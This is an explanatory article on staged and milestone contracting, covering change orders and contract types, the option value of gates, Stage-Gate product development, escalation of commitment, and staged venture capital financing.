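# Staged and Milestone Contracting: Dividing Uncertain Projects into Bounded Phases

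## What it means to commit to a project in stages

Staged contracting, also called milestone contracting, is a way of paying for a project whose cost or outcome is hard to predict. The funder commits to one bounded part of the work, examines the results, and only then decides whether to pay for the next part. Manufacturers develop new products this way, and venture capital funds use it when they buy stakes in start-ups. NASA has used similar contracts to pay for cargo spacecraft, and drug companies have used them to buy the rights to medicines. Programmers now put similar checkpoints between the steps of work they give to AI systems.

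### Why an uncertain project is hard to buy whole

Someone who commissions an office building, unlike someone who buys a washing machine, has to describe it before it exists, and the description costs money. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, base their model of the construction trade on that cost. The buyer chooses how complete a design to write. A fuller design lowers the chance that something will come up on site that the plans do not cover, but each extra degree of completeness costs more when the project is more complex. At some point the buyer stops adding detail and leaves the rest open.

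Whatever the contract leaves open is settled later through change orders, written amendments that add work and money to the contract. The usual causes of change orders are defective drawings, a change in what the owner wants, and ground that differs from the survey. Owners and contractors tend to quarrel over them, since the owner suspects bad workmanship and the contractor blames bad plans. In the construction studies that Bajari and colleagues tabulate, changes moved the final cost by two percent or more in over half the projects. Buildings are a mild case because architects have far more experience designing them than anyone has with a new drug or a new kind of spacecraft.

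The two common ways of pricing such work treat its open part differently. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor receives an agreed sum, so it has good reason to keep costs down but none to go beyond the plans without extra pay. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easier but gives the contractor little reason to economise. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) showed in theory that cost-plus becomes the better choice as projects grow more complex. The Californian building data fit this indirectly. Private owners tended to negotiate contracts for complicated jobs and use competitive bidding for simple ones, but the link between negotiation and cost-plus pricing comes from trade manuals.

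Neither kind of price settles whether the project is worth finishing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, partly addresses this. Under FAR's *Subpart 16.3*, an agency may reimburse costs only when it cannot define its requirements, or estimate the cost, well enough for a fixed price. The contract must also set a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. In one version, the agency buys a stated amount of effort for a stated period, and each renewal is a new purchase with new terms. A cost-plus contract with a fixed fee suits preliminary exploration, but an agency should not normally use it to develop a major system once exploration has shown that the system is probably achievable and the agency has reasonably firm objectives. The type of contract therefore changes as the uncertainty shrinks, and the buyer can reconsider the project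 in between.

### The parts of a staged contract

Economists call the party that commissions and pays for work the principal, and the party that does it the agent. The agent may be a building firm, a founder or a laboratory, and a software system in that role is called an AI agent. A phase is a part of the project with its own budget, task and end point. A gate is the decision between two phases about whether to continue, change or stop.

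A milestone is a result, such as a working prototype, that the parties agree on in advance and that triggers a payment or permission to continue once it is achieved. Milestones and gates often fall on the same day, but a contract can have one without the other. If the principal pays when the prototype is finished and the next phase begins automatically, the contract has a milestone but no gate. The principal also needs the option to abandon, which is the right to stop after a phase without paying for the rest.

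In finance, an option is a right without an obligation. Trigeorgis's *Real Options* applies the term to an oil company with a lease on undeveloped land. The company explores, then builds roads and other infrastructure, then a processing plant, and it earns nothing until the plant runs. At every step it can abandon the project and avoid the remaining outlays if the reserves or the oil price disappoint. Each outlay therefore buys the right to make the next one, and an analyst can value the series as an option on an option. The usual measure, net present value (expected receipts less costs, in today's money), leaves out the value of being able to revise the plan because it treats the plan as fixed. Trigeorgis keeps this measure and adds the value of the options to it.

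### What a gate is worth

Suppose a project costs 10 to explore and 90 to build, and pays 300 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. A principal who must commit the full 100 upfront has an expected profit of 0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10, and should refuse.

Now let the exploration come first and reveal the truth. The principal spends 10 in every case and goes on to build only in the three cases out of ten that will pay:

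−10 + 0.3 × (300 − 90) = 53

The odds, costs and prize are the same as before, but the principal no longer spends 90 for nothing in the other seven cases. This raises the expected value by 63, from −10 to 53. The most the principal can lose before the gate also falls, from 100 to 10.

Real tests make mistakes. Let the gate pass 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Out of a hundred such projects, 27 are good and go through, and 14 are bad and go through:

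−10 + 0.27 × 210 − 0.14 × 90 = 34.1

Two opposite errors account for the missing 18.9. Premature termination means stopping a project that was worth continuing. It happens to 3 projects in 100 and forfeits 210 each time, which costs an average of 6.3 per project. Inefficient continuation means funding a project the principal should have stopped. It happens to 14 projects in 100 and wastes 90 each time, which costs an average of 12.6 per project. A stricter gate reduces inefficient continuation but increases premature termination.

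If the gate passes everything, the value returns to −10 + 0.3 × 210 − 0.7 × 90 = −10. The review adds nothing, because a gate adds value only by stopping bad projects. A gate that stops half of all projects at random is also worth −10. With these numbers, if the gate passes a share *a* of good projects and a share *b* of bad ones, staging is worth −10 + 63 × (*a* − *b*). The exploration recovers its cost once good projects pass about 16 percentage points more often than bad ones. Product development provides some evidence on whether gates in companies stop many projects.

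The same reasoning once bore on a large public question. After the oil embargo of 1973, US officials discussed a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, argued that "should we launch it?" was the wrong thing to ask, and that the government should ask whether the fuel looked good enough to justify one more look. Their small model has two stages, costing K₁ and K₂. The first stage moves the expected reward R up or down by an amount σ, with equal chances. An all-or-nothing buyer goes ahead only if R exceeds K₁ + K₂. A buyer who can stop after bad news goes ahead if

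R + σ > 2K₁ + K₂

K₁ appears twice because the buyer always pays for the first stage but goes on to the second only half the time. In the example above, the stages cost 10 and 90 and the expected reward is 90. Committing to everything still loses 10 on average, but staging has an expected profit once σ exceeds 20, meaning that the first stage can shift the estimate by more than 20 either way. Half the time the buyer will spend 10, stop, and receive no reward. Weitzman and colleagues deny that this money was wasted, since the chance to stop was the reason for starting.

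Their estimate for coal shows how much this can change a decision. In mid-1980, forecasts of the fuel's cost ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. They considered a $10 billion programme that would reduce the forecast's standard deviation by $10 a barrel and be followed by an industry producing a million barrels a day. It made sense to begin the programme as long as the expected cost was no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil, so the government could rationally start on an industry that it expected to lose money. That margin shrinks to zero as the work proceeds, because less remains to learn. They also suspected that three or four stopping points would be practically as good as continuous review, though this comes from a model they call simplistic.

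Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out the general rule behind these figures. Write C for the expected cost of finishing, μ for the benefit now expected, and σ for the standard deviation of that benefit. The principal should continue while

C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all draws that come out at μ or above, so it grows with the uncertainty. Once σ passes about 1.25 times C, the rule favours going on even if the expected benefit is zero. The formula depends on strong assumptions: benefits follow a bell curve, and the uncertainty falls in proportion to the cost still to come.

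Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a seismic test, which doesn't change the oil in the ground but is cheap and may show whether a field is worth drilling. A company can sensibly buy the test even for a field it currently expects to lose money on. Roberts and Weitzman take the order of the stages as fixed, but where a principal can choose it, their argument is a reason to put the cheap, informative work first.

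The calculations so far assume that the principal sees what the exploration found. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, partly relaxes this assumption, because the principal sees when a milestone arrives but not how hard the agent worked for it. With the same effort, good projects reach the milestone faster than bad ones, but bad ones sometimes reach it too, as with the imperfect gate above. Staging can still make it worthwhile to fund projects with poor initial odds that would get no funding as a single block. However, the agent can gain by working slowly, and the effects of such hidden progress are a large topic in contract theory. In Wolf's model, the principal's best contract ends the second stage earlier than would be efficient, so premature termination, one of the two errors, can be something the principal knowingly accepts as well as a mistake at the gate.

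### Three things a staged contract may limit

A homeowner suspects rot behind the kitchen wall. The wall may need a $3,000 repair or a $60,000 rebuild, and no builder can tell which from the outside. So the owner pays a builder $2,000 to open the wall and report what they find. This first phase can have three separate limits.

The limit on loss is the most the principal can lose before the next gate, here the $2,000 fee. Consumer law often imposes such a limit. In 2022, California's Contractors State License Board reminded builders that a down payment on home improvement may not exceed $1,000 or 10 percent of the price, whichever is less. A payment schedule must describe each phase of work beside its price, and a contractor who collects money for work not yet done breaks the law. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission advises owners to hold back the final payment until the work is finished and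 they are satisfied with it. These measures keep what the owner has paid close to the value of the work received, so the owner loses little money by walking away.

The limit on action covers what the agent may do during the phase, and with which resources. The owner might let the builder open only one wall and work only on weekdays, and forbid the builder to touch the load-bearing post or order anything on the owner's account. CSLB's *What is a Contract?* encourages homeowners to write down details as small as saving the old lumber for firewood.

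The limit on aim requires the agent to try to achieve only the present phase, not something beyond it. A builder who wants only to give a true report and be paid for it stays within this limit. One who wants the $60,000 job may keep to the fee and open the right wall, but then describe the rot as worse than it is.

A contract can set the first limit, a cap on the fee, without the other two. The builder is then free to work anywhere in the house and to hope for anything. The cap also covers only the money the owner pays. If the builder cuts through a beam, the damage may come to many times the fee. Where the agent can harm things the principal already owns, a cap on payment makes the principal look safer than they are unless there is also a limit on the agent's actions or an insurance policy.

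The limit on a firm's aim is the hardest to write into a contract. A firm can evade it by "buying-in", which FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* describes as offering a price below expected cost and planning to recover the loss later through overpriced change orders or follow-on contracts. Staging can make this easier, since each unpriced phase is a chance to recover the loss. Under FAR's *3.501-2 General*, officials should therefore seek a price commitment for as much of the whole programme as is practical, for example through priced options, which fix the price of later quantities without obliging the government to buy them. Priced options don't change the firm's aim, but they remove much of the profit from it. They also require a price for later phases before the earlier ones have shown what those phases involve, which is the difficulty that led the buyer to divide the project.

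## Gates in product development

Companies that develop new products run staged projects internally, with senior managers as the principal and the project team as the agent. Both work for the same company, so managers can abandon a project at any time without breaking a contract. The best-known way of organising this work is Stage-Gate. Robert Cooper, now professor emeritus at McMaster University in Canada, developed it in the 1980s after studying how successful teams had taken products from idea to launch.

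NASA had already divided its engineering projects into phases in the 1960s, with a review between phases. Cooper's *Stage-Gate®* (2026) says that reviewers checked whether a project was ready for the next phase but not whether it was still worth its cost. A rocket engine, for example, could pass every test even if the programme no longer needed it. Reviewers in a Stage-Gate process must also decide whether to keep investing.

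Cooper drew that contrast himself, and he has a commercial stake in it. He co-founded and formerly ran the consultancy Stage-Gate International, owns the Stage-Gate trademark in Canada and Europe, and advises large companies on the method. Many of the figures on how gates perform come from him and his business partners. He cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop products used some form of Stage-Gate, and a later survey in which about 54% worldwide used it or a similar process.

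### One product's path through the gates

Suppose an engineer at an appliance maker proposes a blender that makes half the usual noise. The full process has five stages, with a gate before each.

| Gate | What the team brings | What a "go" pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The idea | Concept: quick desk research on the market and the technology |
| 2 | A defined concept and a first view of its appeal and feasibility | Business case: interviews with buyers, technical studies, financial forecasts |
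| 3 | A business case with a product definition and a plan | Development: design, prototypes, planning for production |
| 4 | A working prototype | Testing: trials in people's kitchens, a trial production run |
| 5 | Results of the trials | Launch: full manufacture, sales and marketing |

Each stage costs more than the one before, but by then the company knows more about the blender. Cooper compares this to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as players see more cards. A "go" decision sets the budget, staffing, timetable, next deliverables and date of the next gate. The budget limits how much the company can lose in that stage.

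The decision-makers, whom Cooper calls gatekeepers, are senior managers from several departments. They control the staff and money the team needs next, so they can commit both immediately. For larger projects, the leadership of the whole business often makes these decisions from Gate 3 onward, when heavy spending begins.

Gatekeepers assess both a project's readiness and its value, and value is harder to assess. Financial forecasts are least reliable for really new products, because the main decisions come early, when estimates of sales, costs and time are poor. In *Winning at new products*, Cooper (2006) therefore recommends a scorecard with six criteria: fit with the company's strategy, advantage over rival products, market attractiveness, use of the company's existing strengths, technical feasibility, and reward relative to risk.

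After the team's presentation, each gatekeeper scores every criterion, and a screen shows the scores so that the group can discuss the differences. Suppose the blender's average scores out of 10 are 8, 7, 6, 8, 6 and 5, which add up to 40 out of 60, or 67 out of 100. In an article on overcrowded development pipelines, Cooper gives an example in which 65 is a pass. If the gatekeepers had marked two criteria one point lower, the blender would have scored 63 and failed. Cooper says that such scoring models have predicted outcomes before development with up to 83% accuracy, but the result still depends a good deal on how generously the gatekeepers score.

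A gate meeting should end in one of four decisions. "Go" approves the next stage and its resources, and "kill" stops all work and spending. "Recycle" sends the team back because its deliverables are missing or poor, although the project looks promising. "Hold" pauses a project that passes, either because the timing is wrong or because better projects need the same people.

Managers can put good projects on hold at a gate because they lack staff. In one of Cooper's examples, a company had 16 major projects that needed the equivalent of 60.7 full-time staff, but it had only 26. Managers ranked the projects, funded the top six and put the other ten on hold. Some of those ten may well have been profitable individually, but the company didn't have the staff to run them alongside the top six.

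Managers can also call a gate in the middle of a stage. Cooper tracks projects by a productivity index, which divides a project's expected value by the person-days still needed to finish it and leaves out everything already spent. His "Project Delta" starts a one-year development stage at $16,700 per person-day. Around month seven, customers respond coolly to early prototypes and some tasks take longer than forecast, so the index drops and managers schedule an immediate go/kill meeting. Cooper uses the example to argue against continuing a project because it is on time and within budget. A project can be both and still have lost its market to a rival.

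### Gates that stop nothing

Many companies seem to have gates that pass nearly every project and so add almost nothing. Cooper and his colleagues surveyed 105 business units and, according to a summary in the University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 9*, concluded that the gates some businesses claimed to have were mostly project reviews that rarely stopped a project. The researchers also drew on their consulting experience, so this conclusion is partly a practitioner's judgement.

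In 2011 the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), a benchmarking organisation, and Cooper's own Product Development Institute surveyed their members and contacts and used 211 of the replies. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, report that gate meetings served as updates and produced no decisions in about half of the businesses. Also in about half, gatekeepers did not attend or meetings did not take place. Only 37.3% of respondents said that gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions.

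Cooper and Edgett compared the businesses with the best and worst new-product results. Of the best, 85% had written go/kill criteria, against a quarter of the worst, and 90% had a clear process from idea to launch, against 44.4%. This is weaker evidence that gates cause success than it looks, because respondents rated both their own results and their own practices, and a manager pleased with sales may also rate the meetings generously. The group of best performers was also probably small, about twenty firms, since nearly all its percentages are multiples of five. Edgett is chief executive of Stage-Gate International, which teaches companies to run gates and so benefits from a finding that they run them badly. Still, the respondents had little reason to report empty meetings at their own companies if the meetings were useful.

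*New product success factors*, an analysis of 250 projects, reports that most new product projects are killed, although its own sample contained only 47 killed projects, beside 123 successes and 80 failures. Most projects could be killed even if gates rarely stop them during development, because companies may drop most ideas early and cheaply but seldom stop a project once a team is building it. Cooper's pipeline article also suggests this, citing an industry estimate that of every four projects entering development, one succeeds commercially and the other three fail in the market or are cancelled, often after considerable spending.

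Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, put the success rate of projects approved for development at 30% and call that "worse than the toss of a coin". The comparison is misleading because the success rate depends on how many of the proposals were good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are good. A gate that approves all 50 along with 117 bad ones has a success rate of 30%, even though it stopped 833 bad projects. If 300 of the 1,000 were good, approving projects at random would also give a success rate of about 30%. To judge a gate, a company needs to know something about the projects it rejected.

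Gatekeepers also depend on information from people who want the project approved. A respondent from a consumer products firm told Cooper and Edgett that teams inflate sales targets to win funding. Cooper and Zhao describe teams that define winning as getting through the gate, and rehearse slide decks at the expense of learning from customers. Those teams may stay within their budget and assigned tasks, but they no longer limit their aim to the present stage, since they are also working to get later stages approved.

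### Why managers keep a failing product

Even accurate bad news may not end a project. People often put more into a choice that is failing, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play out an investment decision. Some chose which division of a company should receive funds, and others learned that another financial officer had chosen it. Staw then told the students that the investment had gone well or badly, and asked them to allocate more money. After a bad result, students who had made the first choice gave the same division significantly more than students who had inherited it. After a good result, responsibility for the first choice made no difference.

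Students in a role-play have little experience and no careers at stake. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to keep a newly launched product after its prospects had worsened. In the control condition, 14 of 41 managers kept the product, and in the other conditions between 45% and 100% did. All 20 academic experts given the same financial information chose to stop.

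Part of that team later investigated why. For *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) recruited 142 people, about two-thirds of them full-time MBA students and the rest mid-level managers on an executive course. Each read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for truck emissions, along with an analyst's report that favoured the launch. Participants in the high-involvement group decided on the launch themselves, and those who went ahead became brand manager, with the prospect of a fast track to senior management. The others gave anonymous estimates to a boss who would make the decision, and were then told that they had spent the next two years on a different project.

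Everyone who remained in the study then learned that market share was far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The researchers explicitly showed them that the expected value of carrying on was well below the guaranteed cash from selling the equipment. After excluding 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose estimates implied that they would have, the researchers found that 68 of the remaining 130 (52%) kept the valve.

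People who had made the launch decision were more likely to keep it. Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well each person thought the product would do, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the participants' early optimism, which affected how they read the new figures. A person could escalate without having made the first decision. However, the low-involvement group had still studied the case and formed a view, so the experiment does not show how a complete newcomer would behave.

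### What helps them stop

Boulding and colleagues tried five decision aids on their executives. Better information did little, and having managers commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves did not help much either. The two aids that worked best were having managers commit in advance to a rule set for them and bringing in a new person to make the stop decision. The new person was slightly more willing to stop. Neither aid removed the bias entirely.

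For the blender, a more effective rule might be that the company stops if fewer than 30 of 100 test households say they would buy it. Someone outside the team would set that threshold before the trials begin. A scorecard is looser. Its pass mark is set in advance, but gatekeepers assign the scores after hearing the team's presentation, so their early enthusiasm can influence the result.

*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested two standard prescriptions in a working organisation. It found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones, but reducing the risk of project failure did not help. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques, and one of the three most effective was to make a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding. A company can do that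 by treating a quick, well-judged decision to stop as good work. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former Kodak chief executive who counted a team as a success when it rightly ended its project, and called the result "the world's fastest failure".

Companies that use Stage-Gate do not reliably change who decides from one gate to the next. In the APQC study, gatekeepers changed from gate to gate in 35% of businesses and never changed in 26.2%. Cooper and Edgett attribute these changes to the size of the commitment, with senior people taking over as the sums grow. A senior group that approves development at Gate 3 and then sits at Gates 4 and 5 is judging its own decision. If early optimism is the main problem, even a new gatekeeper may need some shielding from the original business case, though this is an inference from the valve experiment, which did not test such an arrangement.

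### Strict gates and novel products

Stricter gates increase the risk of ending projects too early. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that they can also harm novel products that survive, because rigorous gate criteria can restrict what a team learns during development and so make the product perform worse. For example, a team that has promised its gatekeepers a certain blender for a certain market may hesitate to report, halfway through development, that buyers want something else. Holding to the early definition does little harm for a variation on an existing product, because that definition is probably close to right.

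Hutchins and Muller (2012), in *Beyond stage‐gate*, more broadly criticize planning and budgeting methods that exist to spare managers the embarrassment of missed deadlines and overspent budgets, and that suppress learning. Both work for an innovation consultancy, so critics of gates can have a commercial interest too.

Lenient gates are also riskier for novel products. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research by Schmidt and Calantone in which managers were especially committed to innovative projects and often kept investing after the projects had begun to fail. The products that most need room to change are therefore also the hardest for managers to stop, and relaxing the criteria for them does not solve that problem.

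Cooper's replies mostly adjust the process to the project. Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, denies that Stage-Gate was ever linear or rigid and blames companies for making it bureaucratic. His answers include leaner gates and a version that scales with the project, but also "gates with teeth". Minor improvements can follow a shorter route, technology projects whose product is knowledge have a separate version, and lower-level managers can act as gatekeepers for low-risk work. Cooper and Edgett report that reviewers at one Johnson & Johnson business cut the paperwork for a gate from 90 pages to fewer than five. Cooper also advises companies to set aside a fixed share of the budget for novel work, so that bold projects compete only with each other and don't lose funding to safe product tweaks with reliable forecasts.

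How much freedom to allow a team may depend on its experience. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (Robey, Hellman and colleagues, 2019) found that flexibility helped projects more as team members gained experience, while inexperienced teams did better with structure.

Other companies have put agile methods inside the stages. Agile comes from software, where teams work in short cycles called sprints and show users something that works at the end of each. A hybrid keeps the gates but lets the team revise the product between them. But sprints do not include a decision to stop. Cooper and Zhao repeat a criticism of agile as a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project moves from sprint to sprint and nobody reconsiders whether to continue it. Some senior managers also complained that teams focused on the next two or three weeks had lost sight of the final goal.

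In August 2026 Cooper and Zhao, a former ExxonMobil executive, proposed a different kind of gate. They argue that human judgement under uncertainty is too poor for companies to keep refining the go/kill decision, and that AI tools now let teams build and test prototypes in days instead of months. In their proposal, gatekeepers ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed. If they find none, they give a conditional go and spend the meeting deciding which tests to run next. The proposal draws on Zhao's observations of Chinese firms. He and Cooper say that in fast-growing markets these firms worry more about killing a good product than about funding a bad one, and that they learn by selling early versions.

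The argument is sound where the next step is cheap. In the worked example of the previous section, passing a bad project wasted 90 because the next phase cost 90. If the next phase is a prototype that costs 5, with another gate after it, the same mistake wastes only 5, while stopping a good project still forfeits the whole gain, so a lenient gate makes sense. But a factory line or a product launch is still expensive even when prototypes are quick, and a blender company that passed its product through Gate 5 with little scrutiny would be risking its money on the most expensive stage. Cooper and Zhao do not limit their default to the early gates.

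Gates also depend on managers acting on what the tests reveal. The participants in the valve experiment had fresh market data and a plain comparison of the two choices, and half of them still carried on. To guard against perpetual go, Cooper and Zhao propose dashboards that update a project's value and chance of success daily, so that gatekeepers can call a review as soon as the figures worsen. They found no such dashboard on the market for new product development. A dashboard alone would only give managers better information, which did little to help the executives whom Boulding and colleagues tested. It would come closer to what worked if a bad enough figure stopped the project under a rule set in advance, or passed the decision to someone who had not approved the project.

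## Venture capital: financing a company round by round

Venture capital has rough counterparts to the two aids that worked best on Boulding's executives, a new decision-maker and a stopping rule set in advance. A venture capital fund collects money from outside investors and buys shares in young companies that have too little revenue or property to borrow against. It earns its return when another firm buys one of these companies or the company lists on a stock exchange.

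A venture capital fund invests in rounds. Each round has to last until the company can prove something new about itself. When the money runs out, the company closes unless someone, often a new investor, funds another round. A product team inside a manufacturer, by contrast, continues until a manager stops it.

### How a round works

Suppose a founder is developing a sensor that finds leaks in water pipes, and expects to need $20 million to bring it to market. She owns all 4 million shares. A fund buys 2 million new shares at $1 each, which gives it a third of the company and pays for eighteen months of work on a prototype. The fund can lose at most $2 million before the next gate. The founder then needs another $6 million for trials with water companies, and the price of new shares depends on how the prototype turned out.

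| Prototype | Price of a new share | New shares sold | Founder's stake | First fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | $3 | 2 million | 50% | 25%, worth $6 million |
| Works badly but looks fixable | $0.50 | 12 million | 22% | 11%, worth $1 million |
| Nobody will invest | none | none | Company closes | Up to $2 million lost |

Because the price can change, investors can do more than continue or stop funding. Witt and Brachtendorf (2006), in *Staged financing of start-ups*, note that a fund can also pay less for the same stake, and that this moves risk back to the founder, who loses from bad luck as well as bad work. If a recession cuts the water companies' budgets in month seventeen, her shares sell for less even though the sensor works.

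Founders accept this partly because they also gain when the company does well. If the founder raised the whole $20 million at $1 a share, she would keep 17% of the company. If she instead raised $2 million at $1, $6 million at $3 and the last $12 million at $6, she would keep 40%.

Companies that get through several rounds become safer investments in some respects. The economist Cochrane found that average returns and sensitivity to stock-market swings both decline steadily from first-round to fourth-round investments, and that later rounds more often end in a stock-market listing, but that the risk specific to each company does not shrink. The differences between early and late rounds may arise partly because weak companies drop out between rounds and partly because the survivors are closer to an exit.

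### New rounds and tranches

Investors can also divide the money within a round. The two sides agree at the start on the full sum and the price. The fund then pays part of the sum and releases the rest in instalments, called tranches, as the company reaches agreed milestones. According to *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003), a tranche differs from a new round because the parties fix its price and terms in advance.

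With tranches, the fund in the example might commit $8 million at $1 a share, paying $2 million now and $6 million once the prototype finds nine out of ten leaks in a test pipe. The founder would not have to look for the next $6 million, but she would end up with a third of the company instead of half. The fund would give up part of its option to abandon. If a rival launches a better sensor while she is working and her prototype still passes the test, the fund must still invest $6 million in a product that has lost its market.

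Kaplan and Stromberg studied contracts that 14 American venture firms gave them, covering 213 financing rounds in 119 companies, mostly from 1996 to early 1999. Investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million at closing, and the gap was especially large in companies' first rounds. Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with all 14 firms and think these were probably better investors than average.

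Tranches may be more common in Germany than in the United States. Witt and Brachtendorf obtained payment details for 196 German rounds from the companies and found that investors paid 48% of them in more than one tranche. Using Kaplan and Stromberg's data, they put the American share at no more than 15%. Among German contracts that set milestones, 56% used progress in developing the technology, 41% used sales, and 30% used customer numbers or letters of intent from customers. Only 10% used patents, which were a minor milestone even in biotechnology, where they matter most.

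Milestones seem to supplement other forms of control rather than replace them. In the contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied, companies in which investors held a majority of votes and board seats were more likely to have tranches that depended on performance. The contracts tended to give investors full control if the company did badly and to return control to the founder as results improved. Venture capital contracts therefore limit the investors' losses and also restrict the founder's decisions, more tightly when the company does badly.

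### What the investor cannot see

Even a fund that could see everything happening in a company would want the option to stop funding it. Most economic writing on staging gives a further reason for it, that the founder knows more than the fund and wants something different. A scientist may prefer interesting research to a product that sells, and a founder may enjoy running a company that she already knows has failed. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which the agent (here, the founder) can shirk or act in its own interest because the principal (the fund) cannot see what it does.

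Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested whether funds stage their money to monitor founders, using a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies that raised 2,134 rounds between 1961 and 1992. He treated each new round as an inspection, because a fund looks closely at a company before investing again, so a shorter gap between rounds means closer monitoring. If funds do stage their money for this reason, the gaps should be shortest where founders can do the most damage unseen.

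Gompers used three signs of that danger. The first, the ratio of tangible assets to total assets, indicates how much a fund could recover by selling a failed company's machines and buildings. The second, the market-to-book ratio, is the stock-market value of an industry's firms divided by the value in their accounts. It is high where most of the value lies in future growth, over which a founder has wide discretion. The third, research intensity, is spending on research and development relative to firm size, and indicates how specialised the work is and how hard it is for an outsider to judge. As the theory predicted, funds monitored more often where tangible assets were scarcer, market-to-book ratios higher and research spending heavier. They also gathered information periodically and kept the right to stop funding companies that had little chance of going public.

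These results concern how closely funds watch a company, and they are only indirect evidence of why funds invest in stages. The gap between rounds also depends on how fast a company spends and how easily it can find its next investor, which both differ between industries. *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian 2011) found that funds farther from a company tended to use more rounds, with shorter gaps and smaller sums in each. Distance makes it harder to visit a founder but doesn't obviously change the value of the option to abandon, so this pattern fits the monitoring explanation well.

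Ventures with few machines to sell and heavy research could also be financed in stages for a reason that does not depend on hidden information. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) considers a profitable venture that cannot continue without its founder. Suppose that it needs $4 million and will be worth $6 million when finished. If a fund pays everything on the first day, it holds equipment worth perhaps $1 million to anybody else, because the knowledge of how to use it is still in the founder's head. She can then threaten to leave unless the fund accepts a smaller share, and the fund will take almost anything above $1 million. She would like to promise not to do this, but no court can force her to work. A fund that foresees the threat will therefore refuse to invest, and both sides lose the profit they could have made.

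Paying in stages makes her promise credible. After the first instalment, her knowledge begins to pass into a prototype, drawings and trained staff, which the fund could use or sell without her. Those assets serve as collateral for the next instalment, so a threat to leave puts less of the fund's money at risk. In Neher's model, staging would be useful even if everyone already knew the project was good. Kaplan and Stromberg found that many contracts also made it expensive for founders to leave, by barring them from working for competitors or by giving them full rights to their shares only over time.

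Witt and Brachtendorf's German data fit the agency explanations poorly. They sent a questionnaire to 834 young companies with outside investors and used answers from 89, which had raised 2.7 rounds on average. For the 72 companies with complete answers, they related the number of rounds to risks from outside the company, the founders' experience, conflicts of interest between founders and investors, and the cost of arranging a round. If funds stage to guard against unqualified or selfish founders, companies with less experienced founders or more conflict should have raised more rounds.

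Companies with more conflict had slightly more rounds, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Founders' management experience had no statistically significant effect either, and in one version of the analysis founders with more experience had marginally more rounds, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Companies in fiercely competitive industries did have more rounds, but those in industries with fast-changing technology did not. Cost had the clearest effect. Each extra point on a scale of perceived cost was associated with about a third of a round fewer. An average round took 68 working days of senior managers' time and €35,000 in cash.

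But this is a weak test of the agency explanation. Only about one company in nine replied, and the measure of conflict came from founders, who had reason to play down conflicts with investors. The analysis also doesn't adjust for company age, although a company founded in 1995 had had far longer to raise money than the many founded in 1999 and 2000. In a companion paper on American deals, Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) found that greater internal risk went with more contingencies for the entrepreneur, which is closer to what agency theory predicts. The German results still show that each gate is expensive enough to limit how many a company has. In an earlier survey that Witt and Brachtendorf describe, nearly all of 49 German venture firms thought staging was a good way to control founders, but only 42% actively used it.

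### The investor's hold over the founder

In Neher's model, the founder can exploit the fund once the money is spent. When financing comes in rounds, the fund can also exploit the founder. If the first fund refuses to invest more when the sensor company runs out of money, other investors will ask why, because that fund knows the company best. Its refusal usually means the company fails, so the fund can demand a very low price for the new shares. Economists call either kind of exploitation a hold-up.

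Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, calculated the loss this causes. In their model a company needs money at two dates and can be sold at a third. Its value depends on the founder's effort, which is a burden to her, so she works only in proportion to the share she expects to own. If she expects the fund to take most of the company at the second date, she works less from the start, and the company is worth less to both of them.

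They compared that case with a fund that hands over all the money on the first day. The fund then loses the option to abandon the project, and the founder usually continues even when its prospects have become poor. Even so, over a wide range of assumptions, both founder and fund did better with full payment upfront than with staging by a single powerful investor, because the extra effort was worth more than the wasted money.

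Staging regains its advantage over upfront financing if the fund promises to bring in other investors at the second date on competitive terms. The founder then expects a fair price and works harder, and the first fund earns more despite owning less. In the model, staging with such a syndicate always did better than paying everything upfront. These results come from numerical solutions to a simplified model, and the syndicate in the main comparison pays a fully competitive price. The arrangement works best when the new investors know as much about the company as the first fund does.

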